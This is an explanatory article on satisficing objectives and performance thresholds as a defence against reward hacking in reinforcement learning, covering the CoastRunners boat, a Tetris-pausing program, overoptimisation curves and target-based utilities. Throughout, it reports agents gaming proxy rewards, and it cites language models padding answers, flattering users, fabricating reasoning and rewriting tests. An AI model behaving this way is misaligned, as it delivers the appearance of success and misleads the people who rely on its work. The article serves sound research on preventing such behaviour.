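# Satisficing objectives and performance thresholds in reinforcement learning as a defence against reward hacking

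## Reward hacking and the idea of good enough

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error how to collect numerical rewards. A designer chooses the reward to represent a task, and the learning algorithm shifts the program's behaviour towards whatever earns more reward. If the reward doesn't accurately represent the task, the program can get an excellent score without doing the task. Researchers call this failure reward hacking. One proposed defence is to set a threshold and treat any performance that reaches it as good enough, instead of asking for as much reward as possible. The idea goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, who used the word "satisficing" for accepting a good-enough option instead of the best one.

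### Rewards, returns and a boat race

The program that learns and decides is the agent, and everything outside it is the environment. At each time step the agent receives a description of the current state and chooses an action. One step later it receives a reward, which is a single number, and finds itself in a new state. An episode is one complete run, such as a play of a game or a trip through a maze, after which the environment resets. The return, G, is the total reward the agent collects in an episode of T steps:

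G = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T

Designers often discount this sum by multiplying each reward by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. Later rewards then count for less, and if γ is below 1, the total stays finite even when a task never ends. A policy, π, is the agent's rule for acting. It gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. Because both the policy and the environment can be random, researchers compare policies by expected return, J(π), the average of G over many episodes. The usual aim is to find the policy with the highest J.

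Most of these definitions come from *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. The chapter also warns designers to reward a chess program only for winning, because a program rewarded for taking pieces might learn to take them "even at the cost of losing the game".

The boat-racing game CoastRunners rewards subgoals. Most players try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. Researchers at the AI company OpenAI trained an agent on the score, assuming that it would reflect success in the race. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to meet them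 as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but the agent still scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, and higher than is possible by completing the course normally.

The true objective here was to finish the race well. A true objective is what the designer wants, and it is usually hard to measure during training. The score was the proxy reward, the measurable stand-in. DeepMind (2020), Google's AI laboratory, describes the points for targets as a shaping reward, an extra reward given along the way to make a task easier to learn, and notes that this one changed the optimal policy. Going in circles is the better way to play under the game's score, so the learning worked correctly, and a stronger learning algorithm would only find that strategy more reliably.

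Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and a true reward hackable if switching from some policy to another raises the expected proxy return and lowers the expected true return. Switching from racing to circling does this in the boat example. The gap between proxy and true reward also matters for large language models, which developers now train against proxies. A survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, lists as examples padded answers, flattery of the user, fabricated reasoning and, in coding agents, rewriting the tests meant to check their code.

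### Farming and stalling

The boat in the lagoon was reward farming, which means repeatedly collecting a renewable reward without getting on with the task it stood for. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical office robot that does the same thing: it earns reward for cleaning up messes, so it makes messes to clean. Another degenerate strategy is stalling, in which the agent delays the end of an episode, either because ending it would bring a penalty or because every further step earns reward.

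A famous example of stalling comes from a program that did not use reinforcement learning. *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes software that plays old Nintendo games. The program analysed a short recording of a human player to find locations in the console's memory whose values tended to go up, and used increases in those values as its measure of winning. It then used an emulator to search ahead for button presses that would raise them. This worked well on some games, but in Tetris the program stacked pieces worse than random play would and completed no lines, perhaps, Murphy suggests, because placing any piece earns a few points immediately. Just before the piece that would have ended the game, it pressed pause and left the game paused.

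The same program also paused in Bubble Bobble, another Nintendo game, when its last life was in danger. It waited about a thousand frames until it found a promising continuation, then resumed and killed three monsters. Murphy guesses that a paused game registered as modest progress because a few values in memory, such as the position in the music, kept advancing. By the program's measure, pausing in Tetris therefore both avoided a bad outcome, the end of the game, and counted as slight progress.

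In reinforcement learning, the designer usually introduces the second motive. Rewards per time step are common and often sensible. Sutton and Barto's chapter gives the example of a maze in which the agent receives −1 for every step before it escapes, so it does better by escaping quickly. In another example, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and receives +1 for every step without a fall, so it keeps the pole up as long as it can. The sign of the reward agrees with the task in both cases, and problems arise when it doesn't.

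The arithmetic is short. Suppose a designer adds a constant c to every reward. In a task that never ends, with discounting, this adds c/(1 − γ) to the expected return of every policy, and the ranking of policies stays as it was. In a task with episodes, and without discounting, it adds c × T, and T depends on what the agent does. A positive c favours long episodes and a negative c favours short ones. Take a maze with a prize of 20 at the exit, ten steps away, a pit one step from the entrance that ends the episode for nothing, and a limit of 100 steps:

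| Reward per step | Walk to the exit (10 steps) | Wander to the limit (100 steps) | Drop into the pit (1 step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 30 | **100** | 1 |
| 0 | **20** | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | **10** | −100 | −1 |
| −3 | −10 | −300 | **−3** |

With a bonus of 1, wandering to the limit earns more than three times as much as walking to the exit, and an agent that wandered first and left on the hundredth step would earn even more, 120. With a penalty of 3, the best policy is to end the episode as quickly as possible by entering the pit. At zero, the best policy is to reach the exit, but an agent scores 20 whether it takes ten steps or ninety, so it has no incentive in the return to hurry.

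Experiments with real learning algorithms show the same pattern. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes a test with only three states, in which the agent can move back and forth between two of them until time runs out or go to the third and finish early. One version gives a reward of +1 per step and the other gives −1. The test was run on three implementations of an algorithm that learns its reward from an expert's demonstrations. Two prolonged episodes in both versions, so they matched the expert when the reward was +1 and did worse than random behaviour when it was −1. The third ended episodes early, so it did well when the reward was −1 and badly when it was +1. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) found that agents with always-positive learned rewards survived but left their tasks unfinished. With always-negative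 rewards, agents in the simpler environments completed the task even when they had learned nothing from the demonstrations, only because finishing stopped the negative rewards. A good result on such a task may therefore reflect the sign of the reward more than what the agent has learned.

Removing the bonus is not always an option. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) varied the reward that a simulated two-legged walker received for each step on which it had not fallen, then scored every policy without that bonus. With a bonus of 0, the agent struggled to discover a basic gait; with 1, it did best by a clear margin; and with 5, it exploited the bonus and neglected the other parts of the reward. Designers of language-model agents face a similar trade-off. The training rules in *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) penalise four ways of inflating the number of steps: running the same command three times in a row,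 running commands that only wait, printing fixed text that neither inspects nor changes anything, and spending turns before the last step reasoning without acting. The rules use only penalties, on the grounds that a bonus could itself become a target for hacking.

### Simon's good-enough choice

All these cases involve an instruction to get as much as possible. Simon doubted, for different reasons, that people choose that way. Economic theory at the time assumed that a chooser could assign a value to every possible outcome, rank them and pick the best. Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) argued that there was no evidence of people doing such computations in choices of any complexity. He proposed a simpler pay-off with two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. For example, a man selling his house might decide that $15,000 is an acceptable price and take the first offer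 above it. Simon called the threshold between the two values, written τ here, the "aspiration level", a term from psychology.

Simon anticipated the objection that a seller who finds both $16,000 and $25,000 satisfactory would still rather have $25,000. One of his replies was that offers tend to arrive one at a time, and the seller may have to accept or refuse each before he sees the next. Looking for a satisfactory option can also save a great deal of effort. Simon worked through two chess positions, each with roughly 10²⁴ possible variations over sixteen moves. By looking for a "good" move instead of the "best" one, he had to examine fewer than a hundred lines of play.

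Simon also saw that a satisfactory option may not exist. In later terms, a threshold is feasible if at least one available policy can meet it, and a designer can easily choose an infeasible one. In Simon's account, the threshold rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. *Consideration of the origin of Herbert Simon's theory of "satisficing" (1933‐1947)* (Brown, 2004) traces the concept further back, to Simon's 1947 book *Administrative Behavior*.

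Simon's seller is right that more money is better, but he has no means of finding the highest price. The boat agent was very good at finding high scores, but the scores were a poor guide to what its designers wanted. Simon's case for satisficing therefore does not simply carry over to faulty rewards. In *Satisficing*, a review of more than sixty years of research, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) conclude that satisficing typically does worse than optimising under risk but can be highly effective under uncertainty. A designer with an imperfect proxy is also uncertain, but about how well the proxy measures what they want, and it takes a separate argument to show that stopping early helps with this kind of uncertainty.

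### Two meanings of one word

The argument depends on what the agent is to do once it reaches the threshold, and on this point people use "satisficing" for two different proposals. The first follows Simon and accepts any policy whose return is at least τ:

J(π) ≥ τ

The second asks for a return of τ and treats a surplus as no gain at all:

J(π) = τ

If any policy can reach the threshold τ, a maximiser satisfies the first condition, because the policy with the highest return also reaches τ. An agent that circled the lagoon would exceed a threshold set at the average human score by 20 percent. Simon's seller avoids this problem by taking the first adequate offer, but that comes from his search rule, not from the inequality. The inequality allows a learning algorithm to keep improving its policy after it has passed the threshold.

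Dumas (2023), in *Satisficing Reinforcement learning*, makes this complaint about Simon's definition and redefines the satisficer as an agent that aims for a set expected return and no more. *Aspiration-based Q-learning*, a forum account of the same project, calls such agents "aspiring", which is clearer. An aspiration, in this narrower sense than Simon's, is a return the agent aims to obtain on average, neither more nor less. *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* gives the example of a robot butler that buys apples for a household that eats 21 a week and likes to keep five in reserve. If three are left, the butler should buy 23. Buying 200 would be a failure, even though it would pass a test that required "at least 23".

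Aiming for a specific return rules out maximising, but it does not by itself ensure the intended behaviour. Suppose that in the maze with a bonus of 1 per step, τ is 30, the return from walking to the exit. Wandering to the step limit, for a return of 100, is acceptable under the first definition but not the second. However, an agent could also get a return of exactly 30 by wandering for 29 steps and dropping into the pit on the thirtieth, without ever escaping. If the target is an average, an agent can also meet it by mixing extremes. The same forum post on aspirations gives the example of a system with a target for global mean temperature, which it could meet in expectation by randomising between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

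Some hacks are so easy that no threshold prevents them. Amodei and colleagues considered the related idea of capping the reward an agent can receive, and thought it might work against strategies with a small chance of an extremely large reward. A cap would not stop a robot that is rewarded for seeing no dirt from closing its eyes. Similarly, a threshold of "do not lose" would not have made Murphy's program unpause Tetris.

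A return threshold τ may prevent reward hacking when the agent can reach it through the intended behaviour and would need a degenerate strategy only for higher returns. It is much less likely to work when cheating is the easiest way to reach τ. If the proxy reward was already sound, the agent gives up performance for no benefit. If the designer sets τ too high, either no policy reaches it or only policies that hack the reward do.

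## Why more proxy reward can mean worse results

A threshold on return helps only if the policies beyond it do worse on the true objective. One reason to expect this is Goodhart's law, which states that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. In reinforcement learning, true performance typically rises with the proxy reward at first, then peaks and falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. Researchers call training past the peak overoptimisation.

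### Policies as points in space

To see where the peak comes from, it helps to treat each policy as a point in space. The occupancy measure of a policy, η, records how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted:

η(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

In a world with ten states and four actions, this gives forty numbers, or one point in a forty-dimensional space. To get the expected return, one multiplies each frequency by the reward for that state and action and adds up the results:

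J(π) = Σ η(s, a) R(s, a)

Return is therefore linear in the occupancy measure. Along any straight line between two points it changes at a constant rate, like height on an evenly sloping roof. (It is not linear in the action probabilities themselves, because an early action changes which states the agent visits later.)

Skalse and colleagues use this linearity to show that two reward functions are rarely unhackable. A pair is unhackable if no switch of policy raises one return and lowers the other. Over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, this holds only if one reward is constant, so that every policy earns the same, or if both rank all policies identically. This is because linear returns are like sloping roofs. If two roofs slope in different directions, then from any point with room to move, some step leads up on one and down on the other.

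Skalse and colleagues prove the same result even for the set of all policies whose return is within a fixed margin of the best, however small the margin. Simon's condition, J(π) ≥ τ, accepts exactly this set when τ is below the maximum, so some policies that pass will still have a higher proxy return and a lower true return than others that pass.

A finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic policies in a finite world, is different because there are gaps between the policies' occupancy measures. A designer can therefore change the reward function slightly without reversing the order of any two policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that, if the set contains at least two policies with different occupancy measures, every reward function forms an unhackable pair with another that is neither constant nor equivalent to it.

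The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that gives a reward of 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or leaves it. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning just the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. The first proxy also becomes hackable if the robot can choose at random whether to clean a room. Cleaning only the kitchen is worth 1 but gets a proxy reward of 0, whereas cleaning only the attic, with probability 0.5, is worth 0.5 on average and gets an average proxy reward of 0.5.

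Hackability means only that some change of policy would raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. Whether an agent makes such a change depends on which policies it moves through during training.

### The path that training takes

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain why training on a proxy reward may improve results at first and then make them worse. The occupancy measures of all possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy. The proxy reward and the true reward each define a direction in this space, along which their return rises fastest. The angle between the two directions measures how much the rewards disagree, and at 0 degrees they rank all policies identically.

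Suppose that training always moves in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest, as many learning algorithms roughly do. Inside the solid, training follows a straight line, and true return rises too if the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees. When the path reaches a face, it can't continue straight because no policy exists beyond the face, so it turns and follows the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy. True return may then rise or fall, but it can fall only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy's direction and a line perpendicular to the face.

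A small example shows the turn. On each lap, a boat can race, circle for points or idle. The proxy pays 10 for a lap of racing, 12 for circling and 0 for idling, while the true values are 10, 2 and 0. A policy here is just three probabilities, which are also its occupancy measure up to a constant factor, so the possible policies form a triangle. Training starts in the middle, with all three choices equally likely:

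| Point on the path | Race | Circle | Idle | Proxy return per lap | True return per lap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 7.3 | 4.0 |
| Edge of the triangle | 45% | 55% | 0% | 11.1 | **5.6** |
| End | 0% | 100% | 0% | **12.0** | 2.0 |

In the first part of the optimisation path, the boat idles less, which raises both the proxy return and the true return. Once it has stopped idling, it can raise the proxy return only by circling instead of racing, and the true return drops below its starting level. The two rewards are about 58 degrees apart, and the proxy's direction is only 9 degrees from perpendicular to the edge reached when idling stops. The best policy, racing on every lap, has a true return of 10 but is not on this path, so stopping at the best point along it would still achieve only part of the available true return.

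Proxy return also rises more slowly after the turn, gaining 1.4 per unit of distance on the second leg compared with 9.1 on the first. Karwowski and colleagues prove that this rate never increases along such a path, and use the slowdown as a signal to stop training. A larger world has many faces, and true return could start falling at each turn. This tends to become more likely as training continues, because the proxy's direction gets closer to perpendicular to the faces the path meets.

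Karwowski and colleagues also measured how often a drop occurs in small simulated worlds: square grids up to 14 squares wide, grids with a cliff the agent can slip off, branching trees, and worlds with random transitions and up to 512 states. In each world they drew two random reward functions, took one as the true reward, and blended the two in varying proportions to make ten proxies. For each proxy they computed policies at optimisation pressures from weak to nearly full maximisation and recorded the true return. They counted a drop when the strongest optimisation gave less true return than some milder level, which happened in 19.3 percent of 30,400 data points.

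In about four cases out of five, maximising the proxy was harmless in this sense, and stopping early would have gained nothing. This share depends on the choice of proxies, and some of the blends were close to the true reward. Random rewards in worlds small enough to solve exactly are also weak evidence about the rewards that people write by hand for complicated tasks. Still, a designer can't assume that the true reward will peak and then fall as the proxy reward rises.

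True performance can also follow other patterns. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. The constant makes every score wrong but doesn't change the ranking, so choosing outputs with higher scores does no harm. The paper also cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues of methods that select among a model's outputs. Depending on conditions, stronger selection can lead to steady improvement, reward hacking, an immediate decline, or a decline followed by improvement. In the last case, an agent that stops early may stop when its true performance is lowest.

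Errors in the proxy can also do damage before any peak. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyses policy-gradient training, which makes outputs more likely when their reward is above the policy's current average. If a bad output's proxy reward is above that average but below the best output's, training can stall near the bad output. The best output still has the highest proxy reward, and more optimisation would eventually help, but a low threshold could end training while the policy is stuck.

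### Overoptimisation curves for language models

For language models, the proxy is often a reward model, a neural network that learns from comparisons to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a language model of the GPT-3 generation is optimised against one. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its scores the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels.

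They optimised against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning instead changes the language model itself. To measure how far each method had moved from the initial policy π₀, Gao and colleagues used the KL divergence:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

The sum runs over possible answers y, and the result is zero only if the two policies are identical. For best-of-n sampling they used the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which grows slowly: 1,000 samples give about 5.9 and 60,000 give only 10. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward R, counted from its starting level, followed these curves:

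Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β, which differ between the methods, come from fitting the curves to data. Roughly, α describes the early gains and β the losses that build up with distance. At the peak, the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n sampling the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak lies at

d = α/(2β)

For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β. Setting it to zero gives log d = α/β − 1, and the peak lies at

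d = exp(α/β − 1)

The peak heights are α²/(4β) for best-of-n sampling and β exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. Enough further optimisation cancels all the progress. Best-of-n sampling returns to its starting level at twice the distance of its peak, and reinforcement learning at about 2.7 times. Gao and colleagues point out that the reward formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

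As expected, larger proxy models and more training data led to higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. Proxies of every size predicted preferences little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to achieve the same improvement, so a KL limit that suits one method won't suit the other. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, which favours putting a threshold on the proxy reward itself. Penalising KL divergence had much the same effect as stopping early. It didn't measurably improve the gold reward at a given KL divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this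 result may depend on training settings.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of data to this account. In their theory, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the limit on KL divergence. Raising K helps until it is about as large as log M. After that, the data can't support any further gain. They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the peak gold reward followed the square root of log M closely. If the gain were exactly proportional to this quantity, five hundred times as much data would raise it by only about 40 percent. More data therefore moves the safe stopping point outwards, but slowly.

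### Why the tails of the error matter

A proxy score can be high because the output is good or because the score contains a large positive error. Suppose the score is U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. When U is very high, the more likely explanation depends on the tails of V and X, meaning how quickly their extreme values become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t. Financial returns are a familiar example, whereas the normal distribution is light-tailed.

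Suppose the true value V has a standard normal distribution and the error is independent of it. If the error has the same normal distribution, an output with score u has an expected true value of u/2, which is 10 at a score of 20 and 50 at a score of 100. If the error instead follows Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is bell-shaped but heavy-tailed, the expected true value for large scores is about 4/u, which is 0.2 at a score of 20 and 0.04 at a score of 100. A moderately high score still indicates a better-than-average output, so the expected true value first rises with the score and then falls back towards the average.

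*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both results. One of its models accepts any output whose score meets a threshold, which the paper notes could describe a satisficing agent that picks at random among acceptable actions. If the error is independent and sufficiently light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without bound as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than that of the true value, raising the threshold eventually brings the expected true value back to the average for unselected outputs. The paper calls this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, where "catastrophic" means only that optimisation produces no gain in expected true value.

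Limiting KL divergence from the initial policy doesn't solve the problem if the proxy scores of that policy's outputs have a heavy tail. Consider a policy that behaves like the initial one except that, with probability c/t, it produces an output that scores above t. These rare outputs add at least about c to the average score. As t grows, the KL divergence shrinks towards zero, so a policy can reach any average score while behaving almost identically to the initial one, and its true value may be no higher.

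Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in the reward models they tested. Scores from Starling 7B-alpha were roughly normal across 16,000 texts that another language model had written. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores, but found none that a policy could exploit with only a small KL divergence. If a policy used the best of these texts in 1 percent of its answers, the KL divergence would be 13.35 and the average score would rise by about 0.026.

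Independent, light-tailed error should not produce the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is that the error is not independent of true value, and that outputs with large errors tend to be bad. Gao and colleagues give an example. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn to reward length, and it will keep doing so even for answers so long that extra length no longer helps. Light-tailed error that depends on true value can cause problems in other ways too. For instance, if errors occur only among mediocre outputs, those outputs will get the highest scores.

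Capping the reward, as Amodei and colleagues considered, keeps rare, enormous errors from dominating the average, but it can introduce another error. Kwa and colleagues mention a stock-trading agent whose true rewards are heavy-tailed. If its designer clips the rewards to a fixed range, the agent has no incentive to account for huge gains or losses.

### When the result is a catastrophe

A boat that circles in a lagoon wastes time but doesn't leave the world worse off. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask when a flawed objective leads to much worse results. They study an agent that knows its environment well and perfectly maximises a proxy reward. The proxy depends only on outcomes, and the designer fixes it before the agent learns anything about the environment.

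Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a safety level V†, which lies between two reference values. The first is the value of the best policy that uses no information about the environment or human preferences. An untrained robot, for example, falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second, V̄, is the expected true value when a highly capable agent maximises a reward unrelated to what people want. They assume V̄ is far lower than the first value, because such an agent would rearrange the world for arbitrary ends.

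Their main theorem concerns how much information about the true reward the proxy must contain for the agent to stay above V†. In bits, it is at least

(1/p) × KL( V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2 )

Here σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximises the unrelated objective, and the KL term compares two biased coins that land heads with the probabilities shown. Each outcome has an average chance, across possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about, and p is the highest of these averages. If V† is 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.001, the KL term is about 4 bits. If p is also one in a billion, the proxy would need about 4 billion bits. The factor 1/p appears because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable, so the proxy must identify many good ones in case some are not.

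The theorem makes the strong assumption that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one gives no information about the others. A second version allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes, but none between groups. Human preferences have much more structure than either version allows, so the number of bits is not a forecast. The argument also doesn't cover a designer who keeps correcting the objective as the agent acts, a remedy Marklund and colleagues suggest.

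Another theorem in the same work, called Goldilocks' Law, bears directly on satisficing. It concerns an agent that is penalised for moving away from the best uninformed policies. As long as some of those policies are better than others, then for any amount of information above zero, there is a proxy and a level of optimisation pressure at which the agent exceeds the best uninformed value. Limited optimisation can therefore do better than both no optimisation and full optimisation. The theorem guarantees that a suitable level exists but gives no way to find it.

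A follow-up paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), uses a different pair of reference values. The baseline value is the value of what happens if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value is the value of a very simple course of events unrelated to human preferences. A robot that knocks over a vase falls only slightly below the baseline. The closer an agent comes to the orthogonal value, the more it has undone what people have built up. An agent that stops too early but still improves on the baseline is suboptimal, whereas one that optimises a bad proxy too far may fall well below the baseline. Where such over-optimisation is a real possibility, a designer has reason to accept stopping somewhat too early.

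### When stopping early helps

Stopping at the threshold helps if the policy that training has reached at that point has a higher true return than the policy it would otherwise have ended with:

J_true(π_τ) > J_true(π_end)

The comparison assumes that the agent stops somewhere along the path that training was already following. As in the maze, another policy with the same proxy return may be much worse. In the boat example, a policy that circles on 92 percent of laps and idles on the rest also has a proxy return of 11.1, but its true return is 1.8 instead of 5.6.

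For best-of-n sampling, the curve is symmetric about its peak at α/(2β), so stopping early helps if the stopping point is closer to the peak than the end point would have been. If optimisation would have ended 10 percent beyond the peak, stopping helps only after 90 percent of the distance to the peak, and any earlier stop lowers the final true reward. If optimisation would have ended at more than twice the distance to the peak, the result would be worse than no optimisation, so any earlier stop is an improvement. If it would never have reached the peak, every early stop loses true reward. The same threshold can therefore reduce the true reward from a weak optimiser but increase it from a strong one.

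## Ways to write a target into the objective

Stopping training early leaves the objective unchanged, so the result depends on which policy training has reached when it stops. A designer can instead write the threshold τ into the objective, so that even a perfect optimiser has to take it into account. There are several ways to do this, and they can favour opposite policies.

### Five objectives

In the formulas below, E stands for the average over episodes and P for a probability.

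| Objective | Formula | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Floor on the mean | accept π if J(π) ≥ τ | The average return must be high enough |
| Cap | maximise E[min(G, τ)] | Points above τ in an episode add nothing |
| Success probability | maximise P(G ≥ τ) | Only the share of episodes that reach τ matters |
| Exact mean | accept π if J(π) = τ | The average return must be on target |
| Squared penalty | minimise E[(G − τ)²] | Every episode should end close to τ |

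The floor and the exact mean depend only on the average return, so a high score in one episode can make up for a low score in another. The cap, the success probability and the squared penalty apply a function to each episode's return before averaging. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call such a function a utility and recommend applying it to each episode if every episode's outcome matters, and to the average return if only the long-run average matters. For example, if the target is 10, an agent that scores 0 and 20 in alternate episodes has a mean of exactly 10, but it reaches the target only half the time, has a capped mean of 5 and is 10 points away from the target in every episode.

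The floor and the exact mean also only sort policies into acceptable and unacceptable. If several are acceptable, the designer needs another rule to choose between them, such as staying close to a trusted reference policy or, as in constrained reinforcement learning, maximising some other quantity while keeping the mean above the floor.

The cap and the success probability treat near misses differently. The capped return min(G, τ) equals τ minus the shortfall max(τ − G, 0), so maximising its mean is the same as minimising the average shortfall. With τ = 10, a policy that always scores 9 has a capped mean of 9 and a success probability of zero. A policy that scores 10 half the time and 0 otherwise has a capped mean of 5 and a success probability of 0.5. The two objectives agree on perfect policies. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland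 and colleagues, 2025) points out that the average shortfall is zero exactly when the return reaches the threshold with probability one.

The squared penalty has two parts:

E[(G − τ)²] = Var(G) + (J(π) − τ)²

An agent can reduce the expected squared difference between its return and the target by bringing its average return closer to the target or by making its returns less variable. Requiring the average to equal the target does not limit how much individual returns vary.

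### Racing, circling and idling

Suppose a boat spends each episode racing, circling for points or idling. Racing earns 10 points with probability 0.95, and circling earns 30 with probability 0.99. Failed attempts and idling earn 0. The designer wants the boat to race, so they set the target τ to 10, the score for a finished race.

| Policy | Mean return | Capped mean | Success probability | Squared penalty |
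|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 9.5 | 9.5 | 0.95 | **5** |
| Circle | **29.7** | **9.9** | **0.99** | 397 |
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Without a threshold, circling is worth three times as much as racing. The cap removes nearly all of that advantage, but circling still scores higher, 9.9 to 9.5, because it fails less often. It also has the higher success probability. Under both objectives, points above the threshold don't count, so the more reliable strategy ranks higher. If racing had succeeded 99.5 percent of the time, it would have ranked higher under both. A cap therefore helps against high-scoring but unreliable hacks, but does little against hacks that are easier than the task.

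Racing and circling both meet a minimum mean return of 9. Raising the minimum to 10 would be worse, because it would rule out racing, which averages 9.5, but still allow circling.

An exact mean of 9 excludes a boat that always circles. The boat could meet the target by racing in 94.7 percent of episodes and idling in the rest. It could also meet the target without ever racing, by circling in 30.3 percent of episodes and idling in the rest, since 0.303 × 29.7 is 9. Mixing policies this way can produce any average between the lowest and highest available, so an exact mean limits how often the agent hacks the reward but gives it no reason to do the task.

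The squared penalty prevents this kind of dilution. It is an average over episodes, so an agent that picks between two policies at random gets a penalty between theirs. The mixture of circling and idling has a penalty of 190, and circling on its own has a penalty of 0.99 × 20² + 0.01 × 10², or 397. Racing has the lowest of the three, at 0.05 × 10², or 5.

Racing remains the best policy only until the agent finds a fourth, which is to circle until it has 10 points and then stop. If this works as reliably as circling for the whole episode, its penalty is 0.01 × 10², or 1, which is lower than the penalty for racing. If each lap of the lagoon gave 15 points at once, the boat could not stop at 10. Its penalty for stopping after one lap would be 0.99 × 5² + 0.01 × 10², or 25.75, and racing would still be best.

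A feasible floor on return never excludes the policy with the highest return. A target excludes a hack only if the agent cannot scale the hack down to meet the target. The agent can scale it down by using it in fewer episodes or by using it less within each episode. Requiring an exact mean return allows both, and the squared penalty rules out only the first.

### Utilities that fall above the target

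Vamplew and colleagues arrive at a similar objective from research on agents with several goals. Such an agent can satisfice by turning its attention to another goal once it has achieved enough of one. Some designs switch at a fixed threshold, and others gradually reduce the weight of a goal as its return rises. An agent with a single reward has nothing else to turn to. If each extra point is worth less than the last but still worth something, the agent will keep collecting points. Vamplew and colleagues therefore suggest a non-monotonic utility, which rises up to the target and falls beyond it:

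u = −|τ − G|

In one example environment, several agents gather a shared resource, and an agent that takes more than it needs harms the others.

A cap neither rewards nor penalises points above τ, so whether the agent collects them may depend on how the algorithm breaks ties. The agent may even have a reason to exceed the target if it could lose points later. For example, if the boat could lose 5 points in a collision near the finish, a score of 15 beforehand would protect its capped return of 10, so the agent would collect the extra points. A utility that falls above the target discourages this, although the agent may still collect some extra points if the risk is high.

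The absolute distance |τ − G| and the squared distance rank racing, circling and idling in the same order, but the squared distance penalises rare, large misses more heavily. For example, a policy that misses the target by 100 points in 1 percent of episodes and otherwise hits it exactly has an average absolute distance of 1 and an average squared distance of 100. A policy that always misses by 2 points has averages of 2 and 4, so it looks worse under the absolute distance but better under the squared distance.

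Under certain conditions, adding shaping rewards leaves an ordinary agent's best policy unchanged. Vamplew and colleagues warn that this may no longer hold when the utility is non-linear. For example, an agent with a target of 10 that receives 3 points for intermediate progress might stop after earning only 7 points for the task itself. They suggest treating the shaping reward as a separate objective so that the agent can still evaluate the task objective.

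### Playing to the score and the clock

With a cap, a success probability or a distance penalty, the value of the next point depends on the points collected so far, so the agent has to keep track of them. For example, a boat that stops circling at 10 points needs its score as an input. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't require this, because each further point adds the same amount to the return whatever the agent has already collected. A floor or an exact mean doesn't require it either, because if any policy can meet the target, so can one that uses only the current state.

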